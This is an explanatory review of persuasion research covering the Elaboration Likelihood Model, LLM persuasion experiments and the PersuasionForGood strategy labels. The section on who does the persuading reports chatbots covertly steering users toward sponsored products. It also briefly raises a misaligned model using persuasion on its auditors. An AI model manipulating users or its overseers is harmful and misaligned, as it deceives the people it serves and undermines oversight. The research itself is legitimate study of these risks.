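# Persuasion strategies in AI dialogue: the Elaboration Likelihood Model, persuasive chatbots and the risk of manipulation

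## Persuasion, the two routes, and machines that converse

Persuasive dialogue systems are computer programs that converse with people to change what they think or do. The party trying to persuade is usually called the persuader, and the other party the persuadee. Researchers have built these systems to ask for charitable donations, argue for government policies, talk people out of conspiracy theories and recommend products. Many of the designs borrow from social psychology, and their designers most often cite the Elaboration Likelihood Model (ELM), which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and 1980s.

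*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, or roughly how far someone is for or against it. It defines persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. By that definition, a charity's phone call has persuaded anyone who thinks better of the charity afterwards, even if they don't donate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes any message intended to shape, reinforce or change other people's responses. The first definition depends on a message's effect and the second on the intent behind it, a difference that matters little in practice for a human fundraiser but more for a machine.

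Attitudes are only one influence on behaviour such as giving, voting or buying. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, also lists norms, habits and skills. A person can, for example, admire a charity for years and never give to it because nobody they know does. In the early 1970s some psychologists doubted that attitudes predicted behaviour at all, and researchers took about a decade to specify when they do. An experiment that shows a change of opinion therefore doesn't establish that behaviour changed too.

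### The Elaboration Likelihood Model

Decades of experiments had shown that nearly every variable studied increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even using an expert speaker sometimes made a message less persuasive. To explain these results, Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of such a variable depends on how much the audience is thinking.

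They call this thinking elaboration, meaning the extent to which a person scrutinises the arguments in a message and relates them to what they already know. Elaboration adds the person's own thoughts to the message, and those thoughts account for much of its persuasive effect. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, point out that learning a message is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing one's mind. When people are thinking hard, whether their thoughts are favourable matters more than whether they learn the message.

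Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, and some enjoy thinking more than others do. Ability depends on things like background knowledge, the clarity of the message and the absence of distraction. Elaboration runs along a continuum from none to exhaustive, and the two "routes" are names for its ends. On the central route, attitudes change because the person has weighed the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, they change because of a cue, such as an attractive speaker or a long list of reasons, and the person does little to weigh the merits.

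Mental effort is a poor guide to which route someone is on. A listener might reason at length that a speaker who argues against his own interests must be honest, and accept his conclusion for that reason. Petty and Cacioppo count this as peripheral, since none of the thinking was about the arguments themselves.

They set out the theory in seven postulates. In plain words:

1. People want their attitudes to be correct.
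2. How much they will or can elaborate varies with the person and the situation.
3. A variable can change attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by affecting how much people elaborate and in which direction.
4. Some variables raise or lower scrutiny in a fairly objective way, so that strong arguments and weak ones both become easier, or harder, to recognise.
5. Other variables bias elaboration, making favourable or unfavourable thoughts more likely.
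6. As scrutiny falls, cues matter more; as it rises, they matter less.
7. Attitude changes that come mostly from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-arguments better than changes that come mostly from cues.

Suppose a retired nurse phones people to ask for £10 for a charity that runs children's clinics. She mentions her thirty years in nursing, tells the story of a girl who nearly died of pneumonia, and gives five reasons to donate. Ruth and Tom each get this call, and both agree to give. Ruth has a quiet evening and has been wondering for a week where to donate this year. She asks herself what £10 buys, whether the clinics would manage without it, and how the nurse's account fits with what she has read. Tom is cooking while a child pulls at his sleeve. He notices that the caller is a nurse, that a girl was sick, and that there are a good number of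 reasons to give.

The ELM predicts that Ruth's attitude is stronger than Tom's, even though their donations were identical. Ruth has connected the charity to other things she knows and thought about those connections several times, so her opinion should come to mind more easily and hold up better when a relative complains about charity executives' salaries. She may also trust her opinion more because she remembers having thought about it. Tom's goodwill should fade sooner, unless the charity keeps reminding him. Having given once, he may also read its next letter more carefully and so switch to the central route. If the nurse's five reasons had been poor, Ruth would probably have refused, while Tom might well have donated anyway. Petty and Briñol describe a related experimental finding that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, because it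 interrupts people's agreement with the strong ones and their objections to the weak ones.

The central route does not guarantee good judgement. If Ruth already loved the charity, her careful thinking could consist mostly of finding reasons to keep loving it. Because of this bias, which the fifth postulate describes, a persuader can mislead someone who is paying close attention.

### One feature, several roles

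According to the theory, what a feature does depends on the listener, so the nurse's techniques can't be given fixed routes, with the reasons under "central" and the sad story and the professional background under "peripheral".

Tom treats the thirty years in nursing as a cue that the charity is probably fine, because he thinks nurses are trustworthy. For Ruth they may be an argument, if the nurse worked in these clinics and would know whether the medicines arrive. They may also bias her thinking. Petty and Briñol note that when the evidence for a claim is ambiguous, attentive people have more favourable thoughts about it if they believe an expert is speaking. They add that information about a source can change how hard people think and, when it arrives after the message, how confident they are in the thoughts they have already had.

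Emotion can likewise persuade in several ways. A warm feeling can improve someone's view of the charity without any thought, or influence the thoughts of someone who is concentrating. It can also be evidence. Petty and Cacioppo state that people can scrutinise feelings as well as beliefs when feelings are central to the merits of what they are judging, and a child's suffering is surely central to the merits of a children's clinic.

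The five reasons can persuade by the peripheral route, even though they look like the most rational part of the call. Someone who is barely listening may just count them, so an extra weak reason makes the call more persuasive to that person but less persuasive to a careful listener. Labeling a message a "logical appeal" or an "emotional appeal" therefore does not establish which route was involved. The route depends on how the persuadee processed the message, and identifying it requires evidence beyond the transcript of how much the person was thinking.

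Because the ELM allows expertise to help, hurt or do nothing, a researcher can fit the model to almost any result after the fact, unless the experiment fixed or measured elaboration independently. *The elaboration likelihood model: review, critique and research agenda* (Kitchen et al., 2014) lists the model's descriptive nature, its assumptions and the idea of a continuum among the main issues it faces.

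Two related theories come up often in work on chatbots. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes careful processing from the use of simple rules such as "experts can be trusted", with an emphasis on how both can operate at once. The Persuasion Knowledge Model, set out in Friestad and Wright's 1994 paper of the same name, concerns what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how they use that knowledge to cope. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. Someone who recognises a fundraiser's friendly opening question as a technique is using persuasion knowledge. It is less clear whether people have any such knowledge about chatbots.

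### From scripts to language models

The simplest persuasive chatbots are rule-based dialogue systems. Their developers write the messages in advance, along with rules for choosing among them. A chatbot that asks for donations might send a paragraph about spending when the persuadee asks where the money goes, and a story about a girl when the persuadee declines. More elaborate versions use a trained classifier to interpret the persuadee's replies, but people still write every message.

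A large language model (LLM) composes its replies piece by piece, based on the conversation so far and on written instructions called a prompt. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to hold conversations. Rogiers and colleagues describe a change from selecting and presenting human-written content to generating tailored messages automatically.

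In a scripted system, the designer knows that a given message is an emotional appeal because the designer wrote it as one. An LLM may not follow the strategy it is asked to use. A researcher can ask for storytelling and get a story full of statistics, some of which may be false. Anyone using an LLM to study persuasion strategies therefore needs someone to check what the model wrote.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

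A person who agrees with a chatbot at the end of a conversation may have agreed at the start. Asking people's views before and after the conversation helps, but answers also change for other reasons, such as having already answered the same question. Researchers therefore usually assign people at random to either a persuasive conversation or a control group, and compare the two groups' average answers.

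*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the persuasiveness of LLMs in a study of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final opinion between people who talked to an LLM instructed to persuade them and people who had no persuasive conversation. If the first group ended at 58 and the second at 50, the effect would be 8 percentage points. Other researchers divide the difference by the spread of the answers and report it in standard deviations. With a typical spread of 32 points, an 8-point effect would be a quarter of a standard deviation. Both measures are averages, so the same result could come from many people shifting slightly or a few shifting a lot.

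The meaning of a persuasion figure depends on the comparison used. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. This active control removes any effect of simply having talked to a chatbot. A comparison with a written message instead measures how much more persuasive a conversation is. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. The same difference can be correctly reported as a 41% advantage, which sounds much more alarming.

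When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. Under the seventh postulate, this persistence suggests the central route, but persistence alone cannot establish the route, because Petty and Cacioppo allow that enough repetition of a cue can also produce lasting attitudes.

Effects on actions are calculated the same way, using the share of people who donate or the amount they give. These outcomes are harder to fake than stated opinions. The 2026 experiments measured opinions in three studies and real donations to Save the Children in a fourth.

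### Who is doing the persuading

Worries about these systems differ according to who wants the persuasion to happen. In the most familiar case, a person or organisation directs an AI at other people. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Such work used to require many human workers, which limited scams and propaganda. It also doesn't necessarily require the largest models. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and a second model pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big developers would therefore not cover everyone.

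A company can also steer the users of its own chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a catalogue after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22.3% of the people using that chatbot reported noticing any bias. A chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally did little better than the search page, so the instruction to persuade seems to have mattered far more than the chat format. The case is uncomfortable because the users had come for help choosing a book.

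Finally, a model may persuade when nobody has asked it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) use the title phrase for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where persuasion is not necessarily warranted. In their opening example, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The reply mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling is up 40%, then recommends asking what the school offers. The researchers classify the first figure as social proof (other people are in the same position) and the second as evidence-based persuasion. One could fairly object that this is just a helpful answer, and that the presence of a technique does not show that it changed anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that a model whose goals differ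 from its developers' could use persuasion on its auditors.

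## Psychological experiments behind the two routes

In many of the best-known experiments on the ELM, American undergraduates hear or read a proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they can graduate. Most of them do not want such an exam, and researchers can control whether the proposal matters to them personally by changing only the date it would take effect.

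### Relevance, arguments and expertise

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played a recording of this proposal to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who thought they were rating its sound quality for campus radio. Half the students had read that any change would come the following year, and the other half that it would come in ten years, after they had left. Half believed the recording drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and the other half believed a local high school class had written the report.

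The arguments also varied in strength. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, such as a claim that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, including a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments, were the same length and came from the same speaker.

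The table gives the average attitude in each of the eight groups. The scores are standardised, so zero is roughly the overall average and higher numbers are more favourable. Another 18 students, who gave their opinions without hearing a recording, averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
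| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Overall, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and the commission persuaded them more than the schoolchildren, as almost any account of persuasion would predict. The ELM makes the riskier prediction that these variables interact with relevance, which should increase the effect of argument strength and reduce the effect of expertise. When the exam was imminent, the gap between strong and weak arguments rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, while the gap between the two sources fell from about 0.7 to 0.1. If relevance had simply made students pay more attention to everything, both gaps should have grown.

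The evidence for the second change was weaker, as the change only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the four groups with the distant exam differed reliably from the students who heard nothing. The case for peripheral persuasion therefore depends on the difference between the sources, because the commission did not demonstrably persuade any of these groups.

Relevance had no effect on how many arguments students could recall, which fits the idea that the unconcerned students took the arguments in but didn't judge them. A source can apparently also look expert by arguing well, which complicates the results. Strong arguments raised students' ratings of the author's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while the label "Carnegie Commission" raised them only from 5.7 to 6.8.

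Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with a magazine advertisement. The quality of the ad's claims mattered more to students with a stake in the product, while the endorsers' status as sports celebrities or ordinary citizens mattered more to the others.

### Nine arguments or three

Chaiken (1980) had already varied the number of arguments in a message, two or six, along with how likable the speaker was. Highly involved participants changed their opinions more after six arguments, whoever gave them. Uninvolved participants changed more after hearing the likable speaker, however many arguments he gave. Petty and colleagues pointed out that a person can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so Chaiken's involved participants might just have been counting. That would weaken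 what looks like good evidence for two routes. For this reason, the 1981 experiment varied the quality of the arguments and kept their number at eight.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of the number of arguments, using messages with three or nine. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that participants who apparently followed simple rules agreed more with the nine-argument messages. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* summarizes earlier research as showing that when involvement is high, the effect of extra arguments depends on their quality.

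To see why quality matters here, suppose the nurse who phones Ruth and Tom has four scripts, which give three good reasons, nine good reasons, three poor reasons and nine poor reasons. If Tom only counts the reasons, either long script should persuade him more than either short one. Nine good reasons should persuade Ruth at least as much as three, but six extra poor reasons give her six more things to object to.

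Only the poor scripts can show whether extra reasons persuade through their content or their number, because more good reasons could help with both listeners in either case. If only content mattered, nine poor reasons would be no more persuasive than three to anyone, whereas if only number mattered, they would be more persuasive to everyone. The ELM predicts that nine poor reasons will persuade Tom more than three would, but will persuade Ruth no more, and perhaps less.

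Tom's rule can be reasonable. Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn it from experience, if strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones. But the rule works only while good reasons are easier to find than bad ones, or while finding any reason takes effort. A chatbot can produce a ninth reason about as easily as the first, and Tom can follow his rule without checking whether any of them are true.

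Some evidence complicates the idea that people use the number of arguments as a cue. In Chaiken's first experiment, extra arguments swayed the involved participants but not the uninvolved ones. Petty and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the speaker's likability was the stronger cue for uninvolved people. Chaiken's second experiment fits this interpretation, since uninvolved participants were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. In the 1987 experiment in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students were given either three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and some got to vote on their own final exam questions to make them care. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect. Because nine arguments normally take longer to read than three, people may be responding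 to length as much as to number.

### What counts as a strong argument

The researchers chose the arguments for the 1981 recordings by testing a pool of them. They classed an argument as strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts and as weak if it drew mostly objections. Petty and Cacioppo later defined strong and weak messages in the same way.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) relays a 1990 objection to the ELM by Daniel O'Keefe, who studies argument and persuasion. Suppose an experiment found that strong and weak arguments had the same effect on people who were thinking hard. Everyone would conclude that the arguments hadn't really differed in strength, not that the ELM was wrong. On this view, "strong arguments persuade people who think about them" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried".

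I think that is right about the one claim, but it leaves most of the 1981 result standing.

The definition doesn't imply that the gap between strong and weak arguments will shrink, or that the source will matter more, when the exam is ten years off. Its drawback is that the ELM can't identify a persuasive argument until someone has tried it on people like the intended audience.

Petty and Cacioppo let the audience determine how strong an argument is because people differ in what matters to them. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* cites experiments by Snyder and DeBono that included two advertisements for the same mint coffee. Both used the same picture of a couple in a candlelit room, but one slogan promised a cosy evening and the other described a blend of coffee, chocolate and mint. Across several such products, people who cared a lot about the image they conveyed were willing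 to pay more after seeing the image advertisements, while people who cared less about it were willing to pay more after seeing the descriptive ones. Petty and Cacioppo count both groups as following the central route, since each judged the product by what mattered to them.

A "strong" argument therefore needn't be a sound one. According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, earlier ELM experiments had confused argument strength with argument valence. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken define valence as how desirable a policy's effects would be and strength as how probable they are. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* adds that some of the weak arguments in actual studies simply described less favourable consequences than the strong ones. Careful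 listeners in such a study may have been responding to more attractive consequences rather than better evidence. Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can also construct strong arguments by fabricating information. In those cases, students who followed the central route thought hard and came to believe something on false grounds.

### One route or two

In the 1981 experiment, a one-sentence description of the source came before the much longer arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, found similar differences across thirteen leading studies of the ELM and its close relative, the heuristic-systematic model. They judged the cue easier to process than the arguments in all thirteen, and in nine it also came first. Unconcerned students may therefore rely on the cue only because it is short and comes early.

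Their alternative, the unimodel, treats cues and arguments as evidence used in the same kind of if-then reasoning. A person given an argument might reason that freon destroys the ozone layer, that anything that does so should be banned, and that freon should therefore be banned. A person given a cue might reason that Dr Smith wants freon banned, that Dr Smith is an expert, and that experts are right. People need more motivation and mental capacity when the evidence is more difficult, whether it is a cue or an argument.

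To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson lengthened the information about the source's expertise. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, followed by his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. The résumé showed experience either in university curriculum studies or in physical education for young children. The results reversed the 1981 pattern. On a scale from −4 to 4, the attitudes of students whose own university might adopt the exam averaged 0.22 with the expert and −0.95 with the non-expert. Among students whom the proposal wouldn't affect, Whittaker's expertise made no reliable difference.

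In another experiment, some students had to remember a nine-digit number while they read. A two-sentence description of Whittaker's background still swayed them, but a one-page résumé no longer made the expert more persuasive.

A final experiment with 174 students used no cues. It presented two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and the researchers varied the strength of each set separately. The short arguments worked just as the ELM's cues had. When little was at stake, students averaged 2.20 if the short arguments were strong and 0.93 if they were weak, while the strength of the long arguments hardly mattered. When more was at stake, the strength of the long arguments made the difference, with averages of 1.94 for strong ones and 0.33 for weak ones.

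Defenders of the ELM can reply that the model already allows a source's expertise to serve as an argument. Kruglanski and Thompson also looked at the thoughts students listed after reading. The long résumé seemed to work by prompting thoughts about exams in general and new arguments of the students' own, rather than by changing how they viewed the letter's arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson count this against the ELM, because its researchers had usually measured elaboration as thoughts about the arguments presented. But Petty and Cacioppo's description of elaboration includes ideas that people generate themselves, so part of the dispute is about what counts as elaboration.

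The final experiment is harder to reconcile with the ELM, because it had no source cue to reinterpret. It suggests that ease of processing explains at least some of what the ELM attributes to the difference between cues and arguments. The two theories predict much the same effect for the number of arguments. A long list is easy to notice, so it should sway people who are paying little attention.

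### Pooled results and replications

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 134 effects from earlier studies, broadly confirmed the ELM's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Pooling makes a chance result less likely, but it can't remove a flaw that the studies share. If most of them put a short cue before long arguments, the pooled result has that flaw too.

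Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated a different ELM experiment, which Cacioppo, Petty and Morris published in 1983. The experiment concerned need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, students high in the trait were originally found to be more sensitive to the strength of arguments for a comprehensive exam than students low in it. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* reports that the 2,365 people who took part in Many Labs 3 in person found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones. However, need for cognition did not reliably change the size of that difference, so the project did not replicate the part of the result that bears on the ELM.

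Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication's procedure had limitations. To test this, Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) compared the Many Labs procedure with a revised one and found the predicted interaction only with the revised version. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), with 1,219 participants at nine sites. The revised procedure again produced the interaction, but the effect was much smaller, explaining at most about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. Ebersole and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the original one, so it remains unconfirmed that procedural limitations caused the Many Labs replication to fail. They still recommend using the revised procedure with large samples.

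An experiment needs roughly 300 people to have a good chance of detecting an interaction of that size, about twice as many as took part in the 1981 experiment. The comparison is imperfect because changing the date of an exam may affect people's thinking more than a personality trait does. Neither replication tested personal relevance or the number of arguments.

### Predictions about a new kind of persuader

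According to the ELM, what makes a chatbot persuasive depends on how much its users are thinking. If they have little at stake, weak claims should barely reduce its persuasiveness, and a long list or an appearance of expertise should increase it. Weak claims should make it less persuasive once users care about the answer and can follow it. An experimenter could test this by varying the users' stake and the quality of the claims separately, as researchers did in 1981. The theory doesn't predict how large the effects should be or whether people will treat software as an expert.

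The effect of personal relevance may depend on prior knowledge. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes earlier tests of personal relevance as "somewhat unstable", and its two experiments gave some support to the idea that relevance leads to even-handed thinking only when people know little about the topic. Many students knew little about comprehensive exams, whereas people who discuss immigration or vaccines with a chatbot often already know a good deal and have opinions to defend.

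The classic experiments also used fixed messages. A Missouri student who silently objected to an argument got no answer, and such objections are a large part of why weak arguments fail. A chatbot can answer any objection the user types. It can also ask questions, which may change how much the user thinks. Petty and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved people think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of people who were already involved. Those experiments could not test whether real questions, which the user is expected to answer, have the same effect.

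## Annotated human conversations: seven appeals and three kinds of question

To compare persuasive conversations, researchers annotate them by giving each sentence a label from a fixed list. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) drew up a list of ten persuasion strategies in *Persuasion for Good*, for typed conversations between pairs of people. Developers later built strategies from the list into chatbots, including one called Jessie.

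### Collecting the conversations

The researchers recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and collected 1,017 conversations, a dataset they named PersuasionForGood. Participants first answered 62 questions about their personality, moral views, values and way of making decisions. In each pair, the researchers picked one person at random to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children, which Hackenburg and colleagues also used in their 2026 donation experiment. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both people privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders.

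The donations were real but small. In the example conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the full payment is 30 cents, an amount few people have much reason to think hard about. The researchers also gave the persuaders sample sentences and tips on strategies, so how often a strategy appears in the conversations partly reflects those tips.

### The ten strategies

Wang and colleagues based their list of strategies on theories of persuasion and a first look at ten of the conversations. They labelled sentences rather than whole turns because half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. Seven of the strategies are persuasive appeals, which are meant to change the persuadee's attitude or decision. The other three are persuasive inquiries, questions that help the persuader tailor later appeals and get on better with the persuadee. The table shows how many sentences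 of each kind the coders found in the 300 annotated conversations.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical appeal | Uses reasoning and evidence, for instance to show that a donation has a tangible effect | A donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells a story or tries to arouse empathy, anger or guilt | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
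| Credibility appeal | Cites credentials and the charity's impact to earn trust | The charity is highly rated | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request so that a larger one is easier to grant | A dollar a day can feed a child for a month | 134 |
| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to donate, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or of being helped | The persuader and a brother swapped birthday gifts for donations | 91 |
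| Donation information | Explains how to donate and what happens to the money | The research team will pass the donations on | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinions and expectations | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant past experience | "Have you donated to charity before?" | 151 |
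| No strategy | Greets, thanks, asks for the donation and so on | | 1,737 |

Only two of the ten definitions cite a psychological study. The one for emotion appeals cites a 2007 paper by Sally Hibbert and colleagues on guilt and charitable giving, and the one for foot-in-the-door cites a 1977 paper by Carol Scott. The definition of donation information includes a mechanism, that clear instructions increase self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can do something), but cites no study for it.

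Wang and colleagues don't count asking for the donation as a strategy. They reason that every persuader has to ask, whatever the outcome, so the request can't explain who gives. That makes sense for their statistics, but they also put requests for a larger donation in the "no strategy" group, and asking for more is the second step of foot-in-the-door.

### Labelling a conversation

The printed example shows how the labels work. The persuader opens by asking whether the other person is interested in protecting children's rights. The coders called this a source-related inquiry, although it doesn't mention the charity and would fit "task-related inquiry" at least as well. The persuader then introduces Save the Children, links to its website and says that it helps children all over the world, which makes three credibility appeals. The coders labelled the next two sentences, about the war in Syria,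 as emotion appeals. One of them reports that violence killed or injured 1,000 children in two months, and could equally be a logical appeal because it gives a figure as evidence of need.

When the persuadee asks whether the persuader works for the charity, the persuader says no, but mentions wanting to donate some of the payment (self-modelling). The persuadee likes the idea and asks whether the money would come out of their pay. The persuader's answer counts as donation information. Near the end, after the persuadee offers to match the persuader's gift, the persuader says small amounts mean a lot to people in poor countries, which the coders labelled foot-in-the-door. The two agree to give their full 30 cents each.

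The last label, "foot-in-the-door", is doubtful because the technique is a sequence of two requests, which no single sentence can show. In practice the label seems to cover sentences saying that even a little helps. Wang and colleagues discuss one that claims even five cents can help save a child's life. It makes the request seem small and also gives a reason to grant it, so it fits both "foot-in-the-door" and "logical appeal". Wang and colleagues' examples of logical appeals include telling the persuadee to feel proud of their decision, which most readers would probably call emotional.

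The labels also don't record whether a sentence is true. "I will match your donation" is labelled self-modelling whether or not the persuader donates.

### Agreement between coders

Four research assistants coded ten conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After two further practice rounds on five more conversations, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 in every category and then coded the rest separately.

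Krippendorff's alpha compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree if they handed out the same labels at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The plain percentage of agreement would overstate how reliable coders are on rare categories. Suppose two coders each mark 21 of 1,000 sentences as personal stories, which is about the share in the annotated conversations. If they chose at random, they would disagree on about 41 sentences and so agree on 96%. An alpha of 0.70 means they disagree on about 12, or 30% of 41. They would both have marked 15 of the 27 sentences that at least one of them marked.

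An alpha of 0.70 is respectable for judgements like these, but for the rarer strategies it is based on very few sentences. The 300 conversations contain 91 personal stories, so five conversations would typically contain one or two.

Rare categories also lower agreement in newer work. Two experts labelled 53 chatbot replies for Poungpeth and colleagues. Their kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.85 with all labels pooled but 0.60 when every technique counted equally.

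### Teaching a program to label sentences

Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to assign the labels. Its inputs included the sentence, the persuadee's previous message, the position in the conversation and a score for positive or negative wording. They divided the data into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. On average it was 74.8% accurate, with a macro F1 of 59.6%.

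Accuracy is the share of sentences that get the right label. F1 scores a single category as 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of sentences given the category's label that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of sentences belonging to the category that get the label. Macro F1 is the plain average over all eleven categories, so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 1,737 sentences without a strategy. A program that does well on common categories and badly on rare ones will therefore have a higher accuracy than macro F1, as this one does. It often mislabeled personal stories as emotion appeals and foot-in-the-door as logical appeals, and did poorly on task-related inquiries because they vary so much.

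The paper compares the program with always guessing the most common label, for which it reports an accuracy of 18.1% and a macro F1 of 5.21%. These two figures match different labels. The most common label is "no strategy", at 40.3% of sentences, and always guessing it gives a macro F1 of about 5.2%, as printed. The 18.1% is the share of sentences labelled "credibility appeal" (779 of 4,313), and always guessing that label gives a macro F1 of about 2.8%. The right accuracy for comparison is therefore 40.3%, which the program beat by about 35 points rather than 57.

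The program reached 74.3% accuracy from the sentence alone, and its other inputs added half a percentage point. Later programs did somewhat better. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Know My Emotion?*, reached a macro F1 of 65.4% by combining a larger language model with an estimate of the persuadee's emotional reactions. The language model alone scored 61.7%, and the 2019 program scored 58.8% when they reran it.

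### Which strategies went with donations

After removing repeat participants, Wang and colleagues used logistic regression on the 252 persuadees with labeled conversations to estimate how the odds of donating changed with each strategy. Only donation information had a statistically significant effect. Its coefficient was 0.31, so the odds rose by about 36% for each one-unit increase in the strategy. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient (0.36), but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The coefficients for logical appeals (0.06) and emotion appeals (0.03) were close to zero, and the coefficient for credibility appeals, by far the most common strategy, was slightly negative (−0.11).

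This doesn't show that explaining the procedure makes people give. The researchers assigned roles at random but let persuaders choose what to write, and persuaders adapt to the person they are talking to. Wang and colleagues point out that people who already wanted to donate may have been more likely to ask how. In their printed example, the persuadee says the idea sounds great and asks where the money comes from before getting the explanation about pay. Peng and colleagues found signs of this adaptation throughout the data. Persuaders had a 63% chance of reusing a strategy after a positive reaction and a 75% chance of dropping it after a negative one. A strategy can therefore look effective because persuaders keep using it on people who are already responding well.

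Chance is another possible explanation. With ten strategies and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% probability that at least one will look significant even if none has any effect, assuming the tests are independent.

The persuadees' characteristics were more informative. People donated more often if they were older, were more agreeable, put more weight on caring for others or described themselves as rational decision-makers. Wang and colleagues then looked for strategies that worked only on some people. Emotion appeals were associated with more donations among extroverts, though not overall. Personal questions were associated with more donations among people who scored high on neuroticism, but fewer among people who value authority.

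These results should carry little weight. Wang and colleagues tested ten strategies against thirteen traits, for 130 combinations. Chance alone would produce six or seven significant results, and the published tables contain at least eleven. Several could be real, but the data don't show which. The researchers warn against reading too much into the results, though they also treat them as a basis for building a chatbot that tailors its strategy to the user.

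Many persuadees also broke their word. Of the 236 who agreed to donate in the annotated conversations, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. The paper reports these as 43% and 11%, but 88 of 236 is 37%, and the reported percentages fit a group of about 205. Perhaps the researchers removed repeat participants from one count and not the other. On either figure, more than a third of those who said yes gave nothing once they could decide in private. If the study had ended with the conversation, they would all have counted as persuaded.

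### The same donations with 41 strategies

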